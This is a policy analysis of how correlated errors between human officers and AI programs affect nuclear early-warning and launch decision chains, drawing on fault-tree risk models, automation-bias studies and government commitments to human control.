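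A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them gives the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent.

For a chain with three or more links, even a full set of pairwise comparisons is not enough to determine how often all the links fail together. Suppose that three links each fail on 10 percent of cases and that every pair fails together on 2 percent. The chain fails on 2 percent of cases if those are the same cases for every pair, but it never fails if each pair fails together on different cases.

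Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports a test in which all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model built from pairwise correlations between the models predicted 2.3 percent. The true share is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but evaluators need to count the cases on which every person or AI system fails, rather than estimate them from pairwise correlations.

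### People who make the same mistakes

A fair comparison with AI should also consider whether people fail together. Knight and Leveson's experiment is evidence that they do, since students wrote all of the programs. Half of the nuclear crews at Halden also failed to isolate the damaged steam generator, but only when some radiation readings did not work.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies that a second crew would often fail in the same emergencies as the first. Suppose that readings fail in this way in one emergency in 100. The average crew would then fail in 0.5 percent of emergencies, and if two crews failed independently, both would fail in one emergency in 40,000. But all of the failures occur in the emergencies with bad readings, where each crew fails half the time, so both would fail in one emergency in 400. The second crew would catch only half of the first crew's failures, even though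 it would be right in 99.5 percent of emergencies overall.

People and programs can also find the same cases hard. In the British mammogram test, most of the tumours that the program failed to locate were hard for the readers too.

Warning officers can also fail together because they attend the same courses, watch the same displays and receive the same intelligence about what an enemy is likely to do. Orders and years of false alarms can lead all of them to require more evidence, or less, before giving a warning. A second officer is most useful if they have different training or different information, such as direct access to another sensor.

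There is little evidence on whether people's failures overlap more than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from separate research, so the size of the gap is doubtful. Still, two officers are less alike than two copies of one model, so one officer may notice something the other misses.

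### Showing a person the machine's answer first

Some cases are hard for both people and machines, so both tend to fail on them even when neither sees the other's answer. They can also fail together because a person has seen the machine's answer. People who see a wrong answer are more likely to give it themselves, as the automation bias experiments with radiologists found.

Suppose a program misses 10 percent of simulated attacks, an officer working alone misses 20 percent, and their misses are independent. If either can raise the alarm, together they miss 2 percent. But if the officer first sees the program's verdict of "no attack", and as a result misses 60 percent of the attacks that the program missed, together they miss 6 percent, three times as many, even though neither the program nor the officer's skill has changed.

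The result can be different if the officer alone decides. If the program's correct alarms also cut the officer's misses on the other attacks from 20 to 5 percent, the officer's overall miss rate falls from 20 to 10.5 percent. Even so, it would be a mistake to count the program and the officer as two separate safeguards. Averages can also hide harm to particular people or on particular cases. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the work of 50 mammogram readers and warned that common methods of assessment may miss ways that computer aids make decisions worse.

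When a program filters data before a person sees them, the person will also miss any real threat the program discards. If the program discards the track of a real missile, an officer who sees only the remaining tracks cannot correct the error. The officer can still reject a harmless track that the program wrongly passes on, so the human check can protect against false alarms.

To keep their judgements separate, the officer and the program can both examine the original data and record a verdict before anyone sees either one. A third person can then review the cases on which they disagree. In the Korean study, that would have meant reviewing 104 of the 454 cancers, including 66 that only the program had found. The third person would not have seen the 145 cancers that both had missed, because the verdicts on those agreed. This method takes more work and produces more false alarms to resolve,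 but the officer and the program can work at the same time, which matters when a missile may arrive within half an hour.

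## Models of a whole warning and launch chain

The risk of catastrophe depends not only on how often two links fail together, but also on how often false alarms arise and how later links handle them. Some researchers have built models that combine these numbers for the whole chain. Barrett and colleagues used one to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning. Researchers can also use such a model to estimate how replacing a person with a machine would affect the chain.

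### Fault trees and random alarms

A fault tree is a diagram with the catastrophe at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Analysts multiply along each route to the catastrophe and then add the routes together:

x = x₁ × p₁ × q₁ + x₂ × p₂ × q₂ + …

Here x₁ is the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm, and p₁ and q₁ are the chances of the further failures that must follow for the alarm to lead to war.

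Barrett and colleagues' tree has three kinds of false alarm. The first is an alarm serious enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. The second is a lesser alarm, at the level of a missile display conference, that officers fail to resolve in time during a crisis. The third is a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. This third kind adds very little to the estimated risk.

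The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive at random at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−xt), where x is the yearly rate. At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance is 2 percent in one year and 63 percent in 50.

Barrett and colleagues assume that each country accepts evidence from one type of sensor during a crisis but requires two at other times, so lesser alarms matter only in a crisis. If an alarm takes y minutes on average to resolve and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). The table applies this formula to the model's most likely values, including y = 3.5.

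| Apparent attack during a crisis | Time to decide | Chance the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles heading for the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles heading for Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles heading for the United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles heading for Russia | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

### What went into the model

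The alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 lesser alarms a year and either none or two serious ones. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's rates are similar and that neither country's have changed much since. They also assume that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis has a zero to 6 percent chance of happening each year, with 2 percent most likely, and lasts 13 to 30 days. This averages about 14 hours of crisis a year, but those hours account for about half of the estimated risk.

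There is almost no data on how leaders would respond to a false warning. No leader has launched missiles because of one, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when a leader explicitly considered it, after Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. They started from a uniform prior and updated it with this case, which gave an average launch probability of one in three, with a 90 percent range from 2.5 to 78 percent. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average for a crisis stayed at one in two, with a range from 5 to 95 percent.

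They also had to estimate how often a serious alarm would reach the highest level, a missile attack conference with the president. A simplified calculation using averages shows how much this estimate depends on the absence of past failures. Two countries with an average of six serious alarms every seven years would have had about 63 in the 37 years that the model covers. If none of the 63 had reached the highest level, the estimated chance that the next one would is 1 in 65. The yearly risk outside crises is then

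1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3 = 0.009

or 0.9 percent, close to the model's own figure of about 1 percent. If both countries had always had half as many alarms, the result would still be 0.8 percent, because officers would also have correctly dismissed only half as many. This part of the estimate therefore depends mainly on the number of years without a failure, and only slightly on the alarm counts.

The result also depends on how one event is classified. Barrett and colleagues treat the 1995 alarm as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference when they estimate what leaders would do, but they leave it out when they estimate the chance of reaching that level. Including it there would double the 0.9 percent.

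### The result and its spread

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The mean chance of a mistaken launch was 2 percent a year, the median was 0.9 percent, and the 90 percent range was 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never launch on a false warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The four inputs that contribute most to this spread are the chance that leaders would launch, the number of serious alarms, the time available to decide, and whether an apparent attack comes from land or from submarines. The last two matter because they determine how long people have to discover that an alarm is false. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how people would behave under time pressure, which better sensor data would not resolve.

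Other evidence on how leaders would act could raise or lower the estimate. If two-thirds of real leaders would launch, as two-thirds of participants in The Nuclear Biscuit reportedly did, the estimated risk outside crises would double. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear detonations before launching, and Russian leaders would do the same, Russia's share of the risk would almost disappear.

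Barrett and colleagues checked their result against history. No such war occurred in 37 years, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly risk at 8 percent, well above their mean. This is a weak test, because an estimate of one in a million would also pass. They recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values.

### The case for modelling a war that has not happened

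Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that such models can get more information from history than a count of years without war. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has always landed on tails, but in 1962 it teetered on its edge first. How often it teeters is evidence about the chance of heads.

Hellman's main example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Then a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps, the fire and the crash, from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have led to Concorde being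 grounded before July 2000.

Hellman also argues that even a crude estimate is useful. If the risk from nuclear deterrence were one in 100 million a year, it would be about the same as the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. He puts it at about 1 percent a year, which would give a child born today a 57 percent chance of experiencing a nuclear war within 85 years. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten could still be accurate enough to distinguish these two levels of risk.

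Hellman acknowledges that the risk of war is harder to model than the failure of a cooling pump, which either works or fails, because crises vary continuously in severity and many of the steps to war depend on people. The risk also varies greatly over time. He thinks one month in 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years, but nobody can predict the next such month, so his model uses a constant rate.

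A more serious weakness is that there is little data for the later steps. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25 percent that the submarine B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers reportedly wanted to. For a confrontation with Russian troops in Kosovo in 1999, he suggests starting from 50 percent, because one NATO general gave a risky order and another refused it. One case out of two is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 to 99 percent. Concorde's engineers could study many fires on other aircraft, but there is no comparable set of nuclear confrontations.

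The similar results of the two models also don't independently confirm each other, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's earlier work. The two figures also differ in scope, since Hellman's 1 percent covers every route to nuclear war between the two countries, while Barrett and colleagues' figure covers only false warnings.

These models are more useful for comparing changes to a chain than for predicting its failure rate. If two designs face the same alarms and leaders, uncertainty about those inputs affects both equally and largely cancels out, leaving the effect of the link that differs.

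### Replacing one filter with a better machine

Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning system produces 100 false alarms a year and two people check each one in turn. Each passes on 1 percent of false alarms. If their errors are independent, the number of wrong escalations is

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

or one in 100 years. But if the second person also fails on half of the alarms that fool the first, there is one wrong escalation every two years.

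Now suppose the two people are independent, because the first reads a processed summary of the sensor data while the second looks at the raw readings and telephones other command posts. The government replaces the second person with a program that passes on only one false alarm in 1,000. When each is tested alone, the program passes on a tenth as many false alarms as the person it replaced. However, it reads the same processed summary as the first person, so a misleading summary may cause both to pass on the same false alarm.

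| Second filter | False alarms passed overall | Share passed of those that fooled the first filter | Wrong escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 years |
| Independent program | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Program with some shared errors | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100 years |
| Program with many shared errors | 0.1% | 5% | 1 in 20 years |
| Program that errs only when the first filter does | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10 years |

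The program makes one error in ten years on average, a tenth as many as the link it replaced. The chain still fails more often than before if more than a tenth of the program's errors are on alarms that also fool the first person. If all of them are, the chain fails ten times as often as before.

The answer also depends on the person being replaced. If half of the alarms that fooled the first person also fooled the second, replacing the second with even the worst program in the table would cut wrong escalations from one every two years to one every ten. An officer who only looks at the same screen as a colleague is therefore a much better candidate for replacement than one who checks a separate source.

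Testing the program alone cannot distinguish between these cases. To show that it passes on no more than 1 percent of the alarms that fool the first person, testers would need to see it reject about 300 such alarms without a miss, by the rule of three. Since the first person passes on only one false alarm in 100, finding 300 would take about 30,000 realistic simulated alarms, or 300 years of actual service.

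### Adding the cost of misses

So far the example counts only false alarms, as does Barrett and colleagues' model, so a chain that blocked every warning would score perfectly. A fuller comparison must also count the real warnings that each filter stops.

Suppose that each person in the example wrongly stops 5 percent of real warnings. If their errors are independent, the chain stops almost 10 percent. The program might achieve its low false alarm rate by being stricter, and stop 20 percent of real warnings. If its errors are independent of the first person's, the chain would then stop 24 percent of real warnings and allow nine fewer wrong escalations every 1,000 years. If real attacks happen once in 1,000 years on average, the stricter chain prevents about 63 wrong escalations for each additional attack it misses. If they happen once in 100 years, it prevents only about six.

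Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how a country plans to retaliate. If its submarines could survive an attack, a missed warning would leave it less time to protect people and disperse aircraft, but it could still retaliate. If it relied on launching vulnerable missiles before they were hit, it could lose most of them after a missed warning. The harm from a wrong escalation depends on how the leaders at the next level would respond.

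When every link must pass on a warning, shared errors let through more false alarms but stop fewer real warnings. If the program stopped every real warning that the first person stopped, the chain would miss 20 percent of attacks instead of 24. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much the links' errors overlap, both for false alarms and for real attacks.

### Positions on AI in nuclear command

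This example fits Rautenbach's warning that AI could reduce human error yet subtly increase the danger. The improvement in a single link is easy to measure, but the harm from shared errors may stay hidden for decades. Scharre's concern about trust suggests that the overlap in errors may also grow over time. If operators stop checking the sensors for themselves after years of reliable advice, they will increasingly make the same errors as the program.

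In 2019 the researcher Jaganath Sankaran proposed a different role for AI, which was to help people argue that an alarm is false. This could help in a crisis, when tension makes leaders more likely to believe a warning. But a program that could argue this about any alarm, real or false, would give leaders no information, and they would learn to ignore it.

The program would have to find convincing innocent explanations more often for false alarms than for real attacks. Suppose it finds one for 90 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of attacks. Finding an explanation would then divide the odds of an attack rather than a false alarm by nine, and finding none would multiply them by nine. The program is meant to calm leaders, but it would find no explanation for one false alarm in ten and so would strengthen their belief in a false warning.

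*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, ranks possible uses of AI by risk. The high-risk uses include launching weapons without human authorisation and assessing threats with opaque models that leave people less time to decide. Predictive maintenance and training simulators are low-risk. Sorting and prioritising information in command centres is medium-risk, because it could bias decisions by changing how leaders see the situation.

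The replacement example suggests that this last use could be more dangerous than its ranking implies, because one omission could mislead every officer and leader at once. Hays warns of a related danger, that faster automated processing could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report. He recommends prioritising resilience and redundancy over speed, and argues that nominal human oversight often fails under time pressure and automation bias.

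### What governments have promised

Official commitments differ in how much of the chain they cover. The 2024 American and Chinese statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A country could automate its entire warning system and still keep that promise, as long as a person gave the launch order. France and the United Kingdom promise human control of, and involvement in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions, which appears to cover the warning too. The head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, made a similar commitment to Congress in March 2025.

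American law is less specific. According to Hays, the defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Hays also reports that Strategic Command is exploring ways for AI to speed up human decisions, but that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

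The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 goes further than the American and Chinese statement, because it covers nuclear command systems as a whole and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice. France and the United Kingdom were among the nine countries that voted against it, according to the United Nations, although both have a policy of human control.

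Pressure from other countries continued in 2026. At talks in Geneva in June, many participants insisted that people must make decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. On 4 December, a UN conference of the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

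These commitments require human control but do not specify how reliable it must be. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a program's assessment could satisfy them, and so could one with ten minutes and a separate sensor.

### The missing metrics

In February 2025, 30 specialists from government, research and other organisations met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where to add AI. There was also no agreed way to compare AI with other changes that might achieve the same benefit. Four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control, but there was no shared understanding of what it meant in practice.

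The participants considered AI least risky where there was real data, a clear measure of success and time for people to check the output. They put early warning among the lower-stakes uses, at least for older rule-based software that combines data from several sources. That judgment is reasonable only if officers can still see the data from each source separately.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends developing explicit guidelines and metrics, but does not propose numerical ones. Hays recommends adversarial tests, independent audits and continuous monitoring, but does not set an acceptable error rate either. Judging by the replacement example, useful metrics would include how often the new link fails on cases that fool the others, how many real attacks the whole chain misses, and how much time people have left to check a warning. Evaluators would need to measure these with the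 people who would use the system, in both simulated crises and routine conditions.

They would also need to compare AI with simpler changes. Supporters hope that AI will give leaders more time, but the Washington participants warned that it could encourage quicker decisions. Barrett and colleagues' model offers a benchmark. If the United States and Russia credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk of a mistaken launch would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If each instead took its forces off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the median would fall to 0.5 percent. The figures are uncertain, and verifying where submarines are would be difficult, but neither measure requires a machine to judge whether an attack is real.
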